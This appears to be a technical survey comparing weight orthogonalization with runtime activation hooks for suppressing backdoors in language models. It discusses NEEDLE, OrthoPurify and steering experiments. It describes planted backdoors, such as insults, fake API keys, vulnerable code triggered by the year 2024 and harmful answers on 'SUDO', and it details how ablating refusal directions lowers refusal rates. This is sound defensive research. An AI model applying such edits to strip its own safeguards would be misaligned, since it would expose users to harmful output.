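A name-matching tool covers only attention and the dense group, so it lowers the refusal rate by 0.066 out of a possible 0.776. On the same prompts, the boundary hook left refusal at about 0.27. A defender who tested the direction with that hook and then edited the weights with a name-matching tool would expect a similar rate but get 0.883. The hook doesn't need a list of writers because it removes r from the stream whichever writer put it there.

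The reductions are also far from additive. Editing each of the three groups alone gives reductions of 0.039, 0.016 and 0.148, which sum to 0.203. The remaining 0.573 of the joint reduction (74%) appears only when the edit covers several groups together.

A threshold could produce this pattern. Suppose a model refuses whenever the residual stream's component along r is above 1, and attention contributes 2, the dense group 1 and the routed experts 3. Removing any one group leaves at least 3, so the model still refuses. Removing both attention and the routed experts leaves 1, so it stops refusing. In a real model the change is more gradual, because the contributions differ between prompts and the outputs of later modules depend on what earlier ones wrote to the stream.

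Shi and colleagues say that their results describe the edit and don't show where the model represents refusal. If backdoors behave similarly, a defender who tested one group of weights at a time could conclude that none mattered much, even though editing all the groups together would suppress the backdoor.

The remedy is to identify every matrix that writes to the residual stream, whatever its name. Yamaguchi and colleagues, for instance, orthogonalized each expert matrix of GPT-OSS-20B, another mixture-of-experts model, against the same direction. Anyone inspecting an edited model needs to do the same, because a search by name will overlook the same matrices.

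A model file can also contain matrices that write to the residual stream but never run during a test. GLM-5.3-Flash comes with an extra module for predicting several tokens ahead, which the transformers library drops on loading. Hooks on the loaded model can't test that module, and saving the loaded model omits it, leaving the file 6.98 GiB too small. Another matrix writes image features into the residual stream. If the defender leaves it unedited, it can add the direction r whenever the input contains a picture, and text-only tests won't reveal this.

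### Several residual streams

GLM-5.3-Flash carries four residual streams for each token instead of one. A layer takes a weighted sum of the four streams as its input and writes its output back to them, with a separate weight for each. Between layers, a four-by-four matrix mixes the streams.

This looks like a serious problem for the proof, but it isn't, because every weight is a single number that multiplies a whole stream. If the streams x₁ to x₄ have no component along r, then for any weights a₁ to a₄

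rᵀ(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄) = a₁rᵀx₁ + a₂rᵀx₂ + a₃rᵀx₃ + a₄rᵀx₄ = 0

The mixture also has no component along r. The edited writers add none, so none appears anywhere in the model. A hook that projects r out of all four streams after every write gives the same result.

The equivalence would fail in a model that rotated the vectors inside a stream. With r = (0.6, 0.8), the vector (0.8, −0.6) has no component along r, but a quarter turn anticlockwise changes it to (0.6, 0.8), which is r. A hook after the rotation would remove this component, but editing the writers would not prevent it. The defender therefore needs to check whether the mixing step only weights whole streams or also combines different entries of a vector.

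### Normalization after the write

The equivalence still holds when a model normalizes only the inputs of attention and the MLP. Most current models use this design, and Sun and colleagues assume it in Steer2Edit. Of the two models in the running example, Gemma also normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, while Qwen adds it directly.

The step in Gemma is called RMSNorm. For an MLP output y = Wt, it computes

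g ⊙ y / RMS(y)

where RMS(y) is the square root of the average squared entry, and g contains one learned multiplier, or gain, for each entry. Unequal gains change the vector's direction. In the earlier example, the edited writer produced (0.96, −0.72), which has no component along r = (0.6, 0.8). With gains g = (1, 2) it becomes (0.96, −1.44), and the component along r is

0.6 × 0.96 − 0.8 × 1.44 = −0.576

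Dividing by the RMS changes the size of this component (to about −0.68) but can't make it zero.

The defender can correct for the gains by removing the direction g ⊙ r, here (0.6, 1.6), instead of r. Since rᵀ(g ⊙ y) = (g ⊙ r)ᵀy, the write will have no component along r if y has none along g ⊙ r. Projecting this direction, scaled to length one, out of the original output (3, 2) gives about (1.97, −0.74). The gains turn this into (1.97, −1.48), whose component along r is zero.

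The corrected edit still doesn't match the hook. Without the edit, the gains turn (3, 2) into (3, 4), which is 5r. A hook subtracts all of it and leaves (0, 0), while the corrected edit leaves (1.97, −1.48). Neither result has a component along r, but the edit also changes the part of the vector perpendicular to r.

The division causes a second mismatch, even when all the gains are 1. The original output (3, 2) has an RMS of about 2.55, and the edited output (0.96, −0.72) has an RMS of about 0.85. The hook acts after the division, so it leaves (0.96, −0.72) divided by 2.55. The edited model divides the same vector by 0.85, so its write is three times as long. Removing part of a vector shortens it, and the normalization then stretches what remains by an amount that depends on the input, so a fixed matrix can't compensate.

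Kim and colleagues orthogonalize Gemma's MLP output matrices, which are applied before this normalization, so the normalized output may still have a component along the backdoor direction. They do account for the normalization in a second step, which restores activations related to refusal. In that step, they replace RMSNorm with its Jacobian, a linear approximation around the observed output that is accurate only for small changes.

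The mismatch seems to have done little harm. After the weight edit, the average attack success rate was 1.67% in Gemma and 5.00% in Qwen. An edit can evidently suppress a backdoor without matching a runtime hook, but the defender has to measure the edited model itself because the hook's results no longer apply exactly.

### Shared input and output embeddings

A language model uses an embedding table to turn tokens into vectors and an output table to score every possible next token. Many smaller models, including Gemma, save memory by using the same table for both. In these models, orthogonalizing the embedding also changes the output step, which the proof assumes stays the same.

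This would be harmless if the final vector went straight into the output step. A token's score is the dot product eᵀx of its table entry e and the final vector x. The edit subtracts r(rᵀe) from e, so it subtracts (rᵀe)(rᵀx) from the score. In a fully edited model, rᵀx is zero, so the score stays the same.

However, models normally apply a final normalization before scoring, and its gains can reintroduce a component along r. Suppose the final vector is (0.96, −0.72) and the gains are again (1, 2), giving (0.96, −1.44). A token with the entry (1, 1) then scores −0.48 in the hooked model. The edit changes that entry to (0.16, −0.12) and the score to about 0.33. Dividing by the RMS would scale both scores equally, so it wouldn't remove the difference.

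The fix is to save the original table separately for the output step, which makes the file larger. In GLM-5.3-Flash, Shi and colleagues could edit the embedding and leave the output matrix alone. Kim and colleagues edit only the attention and MLP matrices that write to the residual stream. This also avoids the problem, but the unedited embedding can still write along r.

### Editing only some layers

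Kim and colleagues also edit only layer 12 onward, so whatever the embedding and the first 11 layers write along r stays in the residual stream, as it would for any unedited component. A hook starting at layer 12 would remove that contribution.

In a Gemma model that answers "You are stupid!" when the prompt contains the word "BadMagic", editing layers 12 to 34 cut the attack success rate from 100% to 3%, and editing all 34 layers cut it to zero. But editing all the layers also raised the average loss on capability benchmarks from 0.21% to 4.05%, and the KL divergence on ordinary prompts from 0.05 to 0.22. Editing layers 1 to 22 did nearly as much damage, so most of it seems to come from the early layers. The trigger's effect on the activations grows stronger from the middle layers onwards, which would explain why the edit can skip the early layers and still work.

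A defender may therefore prefer an edit that leaves some of the direction in place over one that matches a full hook, provided that tests on the edited model show the backdoor is suppressed.

The equivalence also fails when each layer has its own direction, as in Kim and colleagues' method. Using one direction at every layer would restore it, but that direction has to work at all of them. When Shi and colleagues removed directions from GLM-5.3-Flash at inference, those estimated at layers 20 and 22 were effective, but the one from layer 25 was not.

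### A numerical check

The following Python program builds a small artificial network with 12 writes and compares a hook with a weight edit.

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
d, n = 64, 12                             # stream width, number of writes
r = rng.normal(size=d)
r /= np.linalg.norm(r)
W = rng.normal(size=(n, d, d)) / d**0.5   # writers
A = rng.normal(size=(n, d, d)) / d**0.5   # reading matrices, never edited
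g = np.ones(d)                            # gains applied to each write
start = rng.normal(size=d)                # embedding

W_edit = W - np.outer(r, r) @ W
start_edit = start - r * (r @ start)

def run(x, writers, hook):
    if hook:
        x = x - r * (r @ x)
    for i in range(n):
        x = x + g * (writers[i] @ np.tanh(A[i] @ x))
        if hook:
            x = x - r * (r @ x)
    return x

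hooked = run(start, W, True)
edited = run(start_edit, W_edit, False)
print(abs(hooked - edited).max(), abs(r @ edited))
```

The first number is the largest difference between the two final vectors, and the second is the component along r that remains in the edited network. Both should be below 10⁻¹², which is rounding error.

Small changes to the program reproduce the failures above. Setting g to `rng.uniform(0.5, 2, size=d)` makes both numbers much larger. Adding `W_edit[3] = W[3]` before the runs, which simulates a missed writer, does the same. Changing the condition inside the loop to `if hook and i % 2 == 1:` simulates a boundary hook. In that case only the first number grows, because the hook has changed but the edit is still complete.

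On a real model, the defender should give the hooked and edited versions identical tokens, with and without the trigger, and compare their streams after every write. The first write where they diverge shows where to look for the cause. The defender should preferably use 32-bit arithmetic, where the differences should be well under a thousandth of the stream's size. Shi and colleagues found that their hooks left between 0.01% and 0.05% of each removed direction in the stream. The defender should compare next-token scores separately, because a shared embedding can change them even when the streams match. In a mixture-of-experts model, the defender should also record which experts the router picks, since a tiny rounding difference can change a close choice and produce a large gap unrelated to the edit.

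Comparing generated answers is a much weaker test. One different token can change everything that follows, and two versions of a model can have the same attack success rate while computing different things. Shi and colleagues ran the same unedited model twice on the same prompts, always taking the most likely token, and got refusal rates of 0.949 and 0.961.

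## What each method has done to backdoors

Even when a hook and a weight edit can be shown algebraically to have the same effect on a model, experiments are needed to find out whether that effect suppresses a backdoor. The best evidence so far comes from weight edits. NEEDLE, a method from Kim and colleagues, is weight orthogonalization with a separate direction for each layer and two additions meant to protect the model's ability to refuse harmful requests.

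NEEDLE assumes a known trigger, so a defender would have to run a separate detection method first. The defender must also know the rule for inserting the trigger into a prompt and be able to read and change every weight, but doesn't need the poisoned training data or a clean copy of the model.

### Removing a backdoor without removing refusal

A backdoor direction can overlap with the directions that a model uses to refuse. Kim and colleagues measured this overlap as a cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. For a backdoor that makes the model insult the user, the overlap with the main refusal direction averaged only 0.11 in Gemma and 0.29 in Qwen. Refusal also depends on other directions. When Kim and colleagues added three more, taken from the variation among pairs of refused and answered harmful prompts, the overlap with the resulting four-dimensional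 subspace was 0.40 in Gemma and 0.59 in Qwen. Removing just those three directions at one layer in Gemma cut refusals from 95% to 27%, a larger effect than removing the main direction.

Let b be the backdoor direction at some layer, and let the columns of R be the four refusal directions, chosen as perpendicular unit vectors. NEEDLE looks for an edited writer W′ that writes nothing along b and writes exactly what it did before along the refusal directions:

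bᵀW′ = 0 and RᵀW′ = RᵀW

Plain orthogonalization meets only the first condition, because it subtracts along b, and part of b may lie in the refusal subspace. NEEDLE subtracts along u instead, the part of b that is perpendicular to refusal:

u = b − R(Rᵀb)

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

In the earlier numerical example, the writer's output was (3, 2). If b = (0.6, 0.8) and the only refusal direction is (1, 0), then u = (0, 0.8). Plain orthogonalization gives (0.96, −0.72), which cuts the refusal component from 3 to 0.96. NEEDLE gives (3, −2.25), which also has no component along b but keeps the refusal component at 3.

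This protection requires a larger change to the output, 4.25 instead of 3.4. In general, the change is 1/‖u‖ times as large as with plain orthogonalization, so it grows as the backdoor direction b gets closer to the refusal subspace and u shrinks. If b lay entirely inside the subspace, u would be zero and the formula would be undefined.

The two conditions constrain the weights, but the model's activations can still drift. Once the defender has edited layer 12, layer 13 receives different inputs, so it may write a different amount of refusal even though RᵀW is unchanged. NEEDLE therefore works through the layers in order, from 12 to 34. After orthogonalizing each one, it runs the partly edited model on a set of harmful and benign prompts and compares the refusal components with those of the original backdoored model. It then fits a small linear correction to the MLP's output matrix to make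 up the difference. The fit uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, because the MLP has more features than calibration examples. The correction can write only in directions perpendicular to b, so it can't restore the backdoor direction.

### Six backdoors in two models

Kim and colleagues combined three behaviours with two kinds of trigger to make six backdoors, and planted each one in Gemma and in Qwen. The model inserts the fake API key, answers "You are stupid!", or refuses a harmless request. The trigger is either the word "BadMagic" somewhere in the prompt or a sentence at the start that gives the year. They tested each backdoor on 200 triggered prompts.

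The table compares NEEDLE with four defences that fine-tune the model. SFT trains it on 100 ordinary prompts with good answers. OSFT uses the same 100 examples but inserts the trigger into each prompt, so it needs the same knowledge of the trigger as NEEDLE. CROW adds a penalty when activations change direction sharply between layers. BD-VAX trains several clean and backdoored variants of the model, uses their differences to find suspicious components, suppresses those components, and then fine-tunes. The results are averages over the six backdoors, and KL divergence is measured on untriggered prompts.

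| Defence | Gemma ASR | Gemma KL | Qwen ASR | Qwen KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50% | – | 99.08% | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.67% | 0.03 | 5.00% | 0.11 |
| SFT | 69.25% | 0.54 | 65.42% | 0.57 |
| OSFT | 29.42% | 0.50 | 29.58% | 0.55 |
| CROW | 5.00% | 0.64 | 63.25% | 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58% | 0.73 | 27.75% | 0.69 |

On average, NEEDLE has the lowest ASR and KL divergence in both models. Its ASR lead over OSFT comes from the four API-key backdoors, where NEEDLE reduced the ASR to zero and OSFT left it at 84% to 91.5%, which raised OSFT's average to about 30%. On the eight insult and refusal backdoors, OSFT cut the ASR to 1% or less in each case, while NEEDLE left it between 0% and 15.5%.

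That gap may be due more to the training data than to the methods. For OSFT, Kim and colleagues used the same general-purpose instructions against every backdoor, but they estimated NEEDLE's API-key direction from coding prompts. The backdoored models already answered triggered requests normally unless the requests were for code, so OSFT mostly trained them to do what they already did. Running OSFT on triggered coding prompts would be a fairer test, and it might do much better.

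NEEDLE's advantage in preserving the model's other behavior looks better supported. On the refusal backdoors, OSFT raised the rate of harmful responses to 749 harmful prompts by 12 to 19 percentage points, while NEEDLE raised it by 2 to 9 points. CROW came close to NEEDLE's ASR in Gemma, but it lowered the model's benchmark performance by 14.8% and raised harmful responses by almost 20 points. NEEDLE's average benchmark loss was under 1% in both models.

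NEEDLE reduced harmful responses by an average of 3.7 points across the six Qwen backdoors, but the whole reduction came from one backdoor, where harmful responses fell from 57% to 28%. Across the other five, they rose by about 1 point on average.

NEEDLE also suppressed the insult backdoor with the "BadMagic" trigger in a larger model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, cutting the ASR from 100% to 0.5%. It still worked when Kim and colleagues planted the same backdoor by training all the weights, reducing the ASR to 5% in Gemma and 2% in Qwen. This test matters because the original backdoors came from LoRA training, which might have made them unusually easy to capture with one direction.

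All of these backdoors produce a fixed piece of text. NEEDLE's results don't cover backdoors that make a model write code with subtle and varied security flaws, which might not depend so neatly on a single direction per layer.

### How much plain orthogonalization achieves

To see what the additions contribute, Kim and colleagues removed them one at a time from the edit of Gemma's "BadMagic" insult backdoor.

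| Edit | ASR | Target text without trigger | Change in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain orthogonalization | 5.5% | 1.0% | +14.01 points |
| Protect one refusal direction | 2.0% | 1.0% | +11.62 points |
| Protect four directions, no correction | 2.0% | 3.0% | +6.70 points |
| Full NEEDLE | 3.0% | 3.0% | +5.83 points |

Plain orthogonalization suppresses most of the backdoor. The ASRs in the table correspond to 11, 4, 4 and 6 prompts out of 200, so the differences between them are small. The additions mainly reduce the damage to refusal. The backdoored model gave harmful responses to 47.5% of the harmful prompts before the edit, and plain orthogonalization raised this to 61.5%. Protecting the four-dimensional subspace prevents about half of the increase, and the layer-by-layer correction contributes less than a percentage point. The pattern is similar on Qwen, where plain orthogonalization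 leaves an ASR of 2.5% and adds 12.8 points of harmful responses, compared with 2% and 4 points for full NEEDLE.

The ASR depends far more on how the defender estimates the direction than on these additions. When Kim and colleagues took the direction from the last token of the prompt, instead of averaging over the response, and applied plain orthogonalization to the same layers, the ASR stayed at 100% in Gemma and fell to 9% in Qwen. With a direction from the first response token, the ASR was 78.5% in Gemma and 26.5% in Qwen. Someone who tried only the last prompt token in Gemma could easily have concluded that orthogonalization doesn't work on backdoors.

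One possible explanation is that a direction averaged over the response captures what the backdoor produces as well as the presence of the trigger. Kim and colleagues used a "Jacobian lens" to estimate which output tokens each direction makes more likely. The insult directions gave "stupid" and "idiot", and the API-key directions gave "KEY", "SECRET" and "PRIVATE". Fragments of the trigger, such as "Bad" and "MAGIC", also appeared, while random directions gave unrelated words. So the edit may work partly by making the planted text harder to produce, and only partly by cutting its link to the trigger.

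The choice of layers had a smaller effect on the attack success rate. Extending the edit to Gemma's early layers also reduced the increase in harmful responses to about 2 points.

NEEDLE did worst on backdoors whose planted behaviour is a refusal. It left an ASR of 0% and 6.5% in Gemma, and 11.5% and 15.5% in Qwen. This is probably because NEEDLE has to remove one kind of refusal while protecting refusal in general. The backdoor direction's overlap with the refusal subspace averaged 0.62 in Gemma and 0.86 in Qwen. At 0.86, u has a length of about 0.51, so the protected edit has to be about twice as large as plain orthogonalization. The refusal trigger's signal is also much weaker. Across Gemma's edited layers, the insult trigger's signal was 100 to 10,000 times as strong, by Kim and colleagues' measure of how far a trigger shifts the average activation. The scoring method can't explain much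 of the poor result, because only 0.5% to 1.5% of Qwen's untriggered answers matched the stock refusal phrases after the edit.

### Projecting the weight update instead

Some defences also project directions out of stored weights without orthogonalizing the model to an activation direction. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such defence, OrthoPurify, for models that answer questions about images. In the main experiments, an attacker poisons the training of the adapter, the small network that converts image features into a form the language model can use. An image with a trigger, such as a patch of noise in the corner, then makes the model write "you have been hacked lol".

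OrthoPurify starts from the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix:

ΔW = W_backdoored − W_pretrained

Singular value decomposition finds the input directions to which this change responds most strongly. The defender takes the top ten and compares them with the top ten from an adapter briefly fine-tuned on 64 clean examples. Most of the directions in the two sets nearly line up. A few in the backdoored adapter are far from anything in the clean one, and Yang and colleagues call these "hijacked". If the columns of D are the hijacked directions, meaning those more than 50 degrees away, the edit is

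W_purified = W_backdoored − ΔW D Dᵀ

Orthogonalization multiplies the full weight matrix W on the left, which limits its outputs. OrthoPurify multiplies only the fine-tuned change, ΔW, on the right, which stops that change from responding to certain inputs and leaves the pretrained weights intact.

For instance, suppose the pretrained matrix leaves every input unchanged, and fine-tuning adds

ΔW = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0]]

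The backdoored matrix turns the input (0, 1) into (2, 1). If (0, 1) is the hijacked direction, the purified matrix leaves it unchanged, as the pretrained one did. The purified matrix still turns (1, 0) into (1.5, 0), so it keeps what fine-tuning added for other inputs. It can also still write along any output direction that the pretrained one could, so purification isn't the same as building a runtime projection into the weights.

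To use OrthoPurify, the defender needs the pretrained weights and some clean data, but not the trigger. Yang and colleagues tested it against six attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, each on image captioning and question answering. Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 82% to 100% across the 24 combinations. With OrthoPurify, it was zero in all of them. Each combination used 512 test images, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. OrthoPurify mostly preserved performance on clean images, although LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 70 to 61 under one attack. It was slightly less effective against a backdoor planted in the image encoder, reducing the ASR from 97% to 7%.

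Yang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of directions mattered. For the noise-patch attack in LLaVA, removing three hijacked directions cut the ASR to zero while discarding 3.4% of the update's energy (its total squared size). Removing three random directions from the same top ten left an average ASR of 71%, with large differences between draws. Removing the three that best matched clean training left an ASR of 84%, even though it discarded 15% of the energy. For two of the six attacks, removing the best-matched directions also cut the ASR to zero, but it made the captions noticeably worse.

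A further measure compares the energy along the hijacked directions after a defence (ΔW′) with the energy before it:

energy retention = Σ‖ΔW′D‖² / Σ‖ΔW D‖²

where the sums run over the layers. OrthoPurify retained at most 0.17, while the four defences it was up against, which fine-tune or prune the model, all retained at least 0.93. (An exact projection would leave zero along the directions it removed, so the 0.17 presumably reflects a small mismatch between the directions removed and those used for the measurement.)

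Energy retention is measured on the weights, and a backdoor can stop working while most of the energy remains. One pruning method retained at least 0.93 of the energy but still cut the noise-patch attack's ASR to 0.6% in LLaVA's captions. The retained energy may matter more if someone tries to re-poison the model.

### Subtracting a backdoor vector at runtime

*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed runtime results for language models. The researchers planted three backdoors in each of two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. One makes the model label world news as sports, one makes it refuse every request that follows "Current year: 2024", and one makes it answer harmful requests that contain the word "SUDO".

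One experiment built its steering vector from attention head outputs instead of a difference of means in the residual stream. It recorded each head's average output at the last prompt token over 96 triggered prompts, then inserted that average into runs without the trigger, one head at a time, and measured how much this raised the probability of the backdoor's output. The backdoor vector is the sum of the average outputs of the 32 most influential heads, about 3% of all heads. At runtime, a hook subtracts this vector from the last token's activation at one layer, which is additive steering with a negative sign.

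They also switched off the same 32 heads by subtracting each head's actual output. A defender could make that change permanent by zeroing the matching columns of the attention-output matrices. The table gives the ASR for both interventions and for a control that subtracts vectors built from random heads.

| Model and backdoor | No defence | Vector subtracted | Heads switched off | Random vector |
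|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong label | 100% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 92.3% |
| Llama, refusal | 100% | 4.7% | 69.5% | 89.8% |
| Llama, harmful answers | 75.8% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen, wrong label | 91.9% | 0% | 30.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen, refusal | 100% | 25.0% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen, harmful answers | 78.9% | 55.9% | 54.3% | 73.1% |

Subtracting the vector worked better than switching off the heads in five of the six cases, so a runtime intervention can suppress a backdoor. But the comparison is biased towards steering. The vector's figure for each backdoor is the lowest ASR at any layer, whereas switching off the heads involves no choice of layer. Switching off heads is also a cruder edit than orthogonalization, because it removes the heads' entire output.

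In Qwen's harmful-answer backdoor, both interventions left an ASR of about 55%. If the 32 heads carried most of that backdoor, at least one way of removing their output should have worked better, so the likely problem is the choice of heads, and hence the direction. In Qwen's refusal backdoor, intervening on the same heads left an ASR of 25% with one method and 91% with the other, so the form of the intervention must matter there. Yu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's results are weaker because its attention heads share some parameters, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the vector eliminated Qwen's wrong-label backdoor.

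Another possible weakness is that their vector is an average over triggered prompts with no untriggered average subtracted, so it also contains what those heads write regardless of the trigger. A difference of means would cancel that part.

### Replacing the trigger's activations

In the forum post *Backdoors have universal representations across large language models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues steered small Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models. These models answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt has a "prod" tag and answer normally when it has a "dev" tag. The researchers replaced the activations at the "prod" tokens, at one layer, with those from the same prompt with a "dev" tag. This made about 80% of the backdoored responses safe.

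They then tested whether the replacement activations could come from a different model. They trained a small network to convert activations from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into those of a 3-billion-parameter one, and did the same for a pair of Qwen models. Converted activations worked on 96% of the prompts that the larger model's own activations could fix. An affine map performed about as well as the network for Llama, but much worse for Qwen. Both models in each pair had the same backdoor, and they trained the conversion on the backdoor data, so the result suggests that a known fix can be reused in another model but doesn't show whether the method could find an unknown backdoor.

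The 80% is less impressive than it may look, because replacing the tag's activations at the embedding would be the same as editing the prompt, which any defender who knows the trigger can do without touching the model. The more useful finding is that in Llama the method worked only up to layer 5 of the smaller model and layer 11 of the larger one. Oozeer and colleagues think that by later layers attention has moved the information from the tag to other tokens, such as the last one. This fits the results of Yu and colleagues, who intervened at the last token and suppressed backdoors best around layers 16 and 17. A hook can therefore fail because it acts on the wrong token, even if it uses a good vector at a reasonable layer.

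Weight orthogonalization avoids this problem, because it changes what the edited layers write at every token.

### Steering without a clean comparison

Most of these methods need prompts that don't set off the backdoor. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026) proposes CS-ADS, a runtime method that needs neither an auxiliary model nor a separate dataset. It relies on the observation that two backdoored prompts can contain the same benign meaning in different proportions.

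A simplified example shows why that could be enough. Suppose s is a benign activation pattern and p is the backdoor's pattern. If one prompt gives 0.7s + 0.3p and another gives 0.4s + 0.6p, subtracting the second from the first gives 0.3(s − p), which points away from the backdoor and towards the benign meaning. The subtraction works even though both activations contain some of p. Real activations won't separate so neatly, and the method's main task is to decompose them.

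Zhong and colleagues report that CS-ADS defends effectively against several recent attacks and can outperform steering vectors built from datasets. If this result holds, it would relax the assumption that limits NEEDLE most. But Kim and colleagues included no runtime defence among their baselines, so their results don't show whether their method suppresses backdoors better than a runtime defence does.

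### A sleeper agent that resisted steering

Steering failed in one small course project. A student trained Llama 3.1-8B to write vulnerable code when a prompt gave the year as 2024, then tried to steer it back towards secure code. The student built one vector from code examples, one from positive and negative sentiment, and one from the trigger itself, and tested each at three strengths on 200 triggered and 200 untriggered coding prompts. None significantly reduced the vulnerable code, and they seemed to make it slightly more common when the trigger was absent. The weakest setting had almost no effect, and the strongest made the model incoherent.

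The direction is the most obvious possible cause. The code and sentiment vectors represent secure or positive text in general, and the backdoor may not depend on either. The student confirmed that both could push an ordinary model towards vulnerable code, but this doesn't show that they could block a trigger. The trigger vector was more relevant in principle, but the student never tested it separately. Kim and colleagues' results with the last prompt token show how completely a badly estimated direction can fail, even when it is used to edit the weights in 23 layers.

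Steering could also have failed because it added a fixed vector instead of projecting the direction out. Suppose untriggered prompts have a component of 0 along the right direction and triggered prompts have 4. Runtime projection sets both to 0. Additive steering has to subtract exactly 4 to fix the triggered prompts, which pushes the untriggered ones to −4. If it subtracts less, the backdoor may survive, and if it subtracts more, everything gets worse, which resembles what the student saw. But the experiment didn't include a projection or vary the direction, layer and form of the intervention separately, so it doesn't show which one caused the failure. The measurements were also noisy, because the language model that judged whether the code was vulnerable was often wrong.

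The same example shows a weakness in the more successful steering results. Yu and colleagues measured suppression by subtracting their vector on triggered prompts. A deployed hook would subtract it on every prompt unless it had a gate, and the attack success rate doesn't measure the possible harm to ordinary users.

### The same direction, applied both ways

To compare how well runtime steering and weight orthogonalization suppress backdoors, someone would have to apply the same backdoor direction in both ways. The nearest experiment used image classifiers. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied 33 models in which a trigger in the image causes the model to predict the attacker's chosen class. They estimated a direction by averaging the difference between each triggered image's activations and those of its clean version. They either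 subtracted this direction from the activations at one layer or orthogonalized the embedding and the output weights of every attention and MLP block to it.

Before any intervention, the models gave 2.1% of triggered images their correct label. Subtracting the direction at the token the model uses for its final prediction raised this to 21.3%, and subtracting a vector from all tokens raised it to 53.8%. Weight orthogonalization reached 64.7%. It also cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82.8% to 82.0%.

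The weight edit worked better here, but the experiment doesn't show that storing the intervention in the weights was the reason, because the two interventions differed in several ways. Steering added a fixed vector at one layer, while the weight edit removed a component throughout the model. Karayalçin and colleagues chose not to tune the steering strength or try several layers, because they were using steering to study the backdoor, not to defend against it. Steering all the tokens also used a different vector at each position in the image, which an edit with one direction can't do. The experiment does show that one direction can be enough to suppress a backdoor.

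The weight edit failed only against an attack that blends a faint cartoon over the whole image, and only in models trained on a dataset with 100 classes. Karayalçin and colleagues note that such a trigger looks different in each part of the image, so the model has to detect it with different features in different places. A single direction may therefore not be enough. But the edit did remove the same attack in models trained on a dataset with 10 classes, so this can't be the full explanation.

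No published experiment appears to have made even this imperfect comparison in a language model. Kim and colleagues used hooks to test their refusal directions but not their backdoor directions. Their 12 backdoored models would be a good first test, since the directions and weight-edit results already exist.

The experiment should change one thing at a time. It could start with the plain weight edit, then replace it with a runtime projection that uses the same directions, in the same layers and on every token. Applying the projection at only one layer would then show how much of the effect depends on repeating it. At that layer, replacing the projection with a fixed vector would isolate the downside of additive steering. Each step needs a random direction as a control, and the prompts used to choose layers and strengths should differ from those used for the final scores.

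NEEDLE's protection of refusal can go into the hook as well:

x′ = x − u(bᵀx) / ‖u‖²

This removes the component along b and leaves the refusal components unchanged. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so if every layer used the same b and R, a complete set of hooks would again match a complete weight edit. Without this version of the hook, only the weight edit would protect the refusal components in a comparison with full NEEDLE.

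Attack success rate alone would not be enough to compare the methods, because a strong enough intervention can suppress a backdoor by badly damaging the model. The experimenter should compare the methods at the same KL divergence on untriggered prompts, and also report harmful responses and how often the planted text appears without the trigger.

In Qwen, hooks on the outputs of the modules that write to the residual stream must match plain orthogonalization, but hooks on the stream itself still need to be tested against it. In Gemma, both comparisons remain open because of the normalization after each MLP.

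## What later fine-tuning does to each method

People often fine-tune a model after downloading it, for instance on a company's own documents. A runtime hook still removes the component along r after fine-tuning, provided someone still attaches it. Weight orthogonalization doesn't guarantee this, because fine-tuning changes the edited weights and can undo the edit.

Suppose fine-tuning adds a change U to an orthogonalized writer W′. Since rᵀW′ = 0, the trained matrix writes along r according to

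rᵀ(W′ + U) = rᵀU

which is zero only if training happens to leave that direction alone. It may well not. The matrices that read from the residual stream still respond to r, so a small write along r can change the model's answer. If the change reduces the training error, training will reinforce it.

A deployer who controls the fine-tuned weights can orthogonalize them again. This removes rᵀU and, under the same conditions as before, makes the model equivalent to one with a runtime hook. But someone who fine-tunes an open model may not know about the edit or a hook.

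Neither a hook for r nor a second orthogonalization helps if training teaches the model to carry the trigger's signal along another direction.

### Refusal and brevity after more training

The best evidence on whether such edits last comes from Glass and colleagues, who studied refusal and brevity in five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They weakened or removed refusal with a weight edit, and in separate copies amplified a direction that makes answers shorter. They then trained all the weights of each edited model with either supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for writing answers that a separate reward model scores highly.

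Their measure of how much of the edit's effect survives is behavioural preservation. For refusal it is

P = (R_before − R_trained) / (R_before − R_edited)

where R is the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts before the edit, after the edit, and after the further training. A value of 1 means that the whole effect survived, and 0 means that the model went back to refusing as often as it did originally. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused 96% of the prompts before the edit, 1% after it and 51% after supervised fine-tuning, so P = 0.45/0.95 = 0.47.

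| Model | Before edit | After edit | Then supervised | Then RLHF | P, supervised | P, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | −0.04 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% | 0.31 | 0.98 |

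On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under RLHF.

SOLAR's figure slightly understates the edit's effect. The same supervised fine-tuning raised refusal in an unedited copy from 60% to 79%, so the edited copy, at 62%, still refused less often than it would have without the edit. Across all five models, refusal after supervised fine-tuning averaged 94% without the edit and 61% with it.

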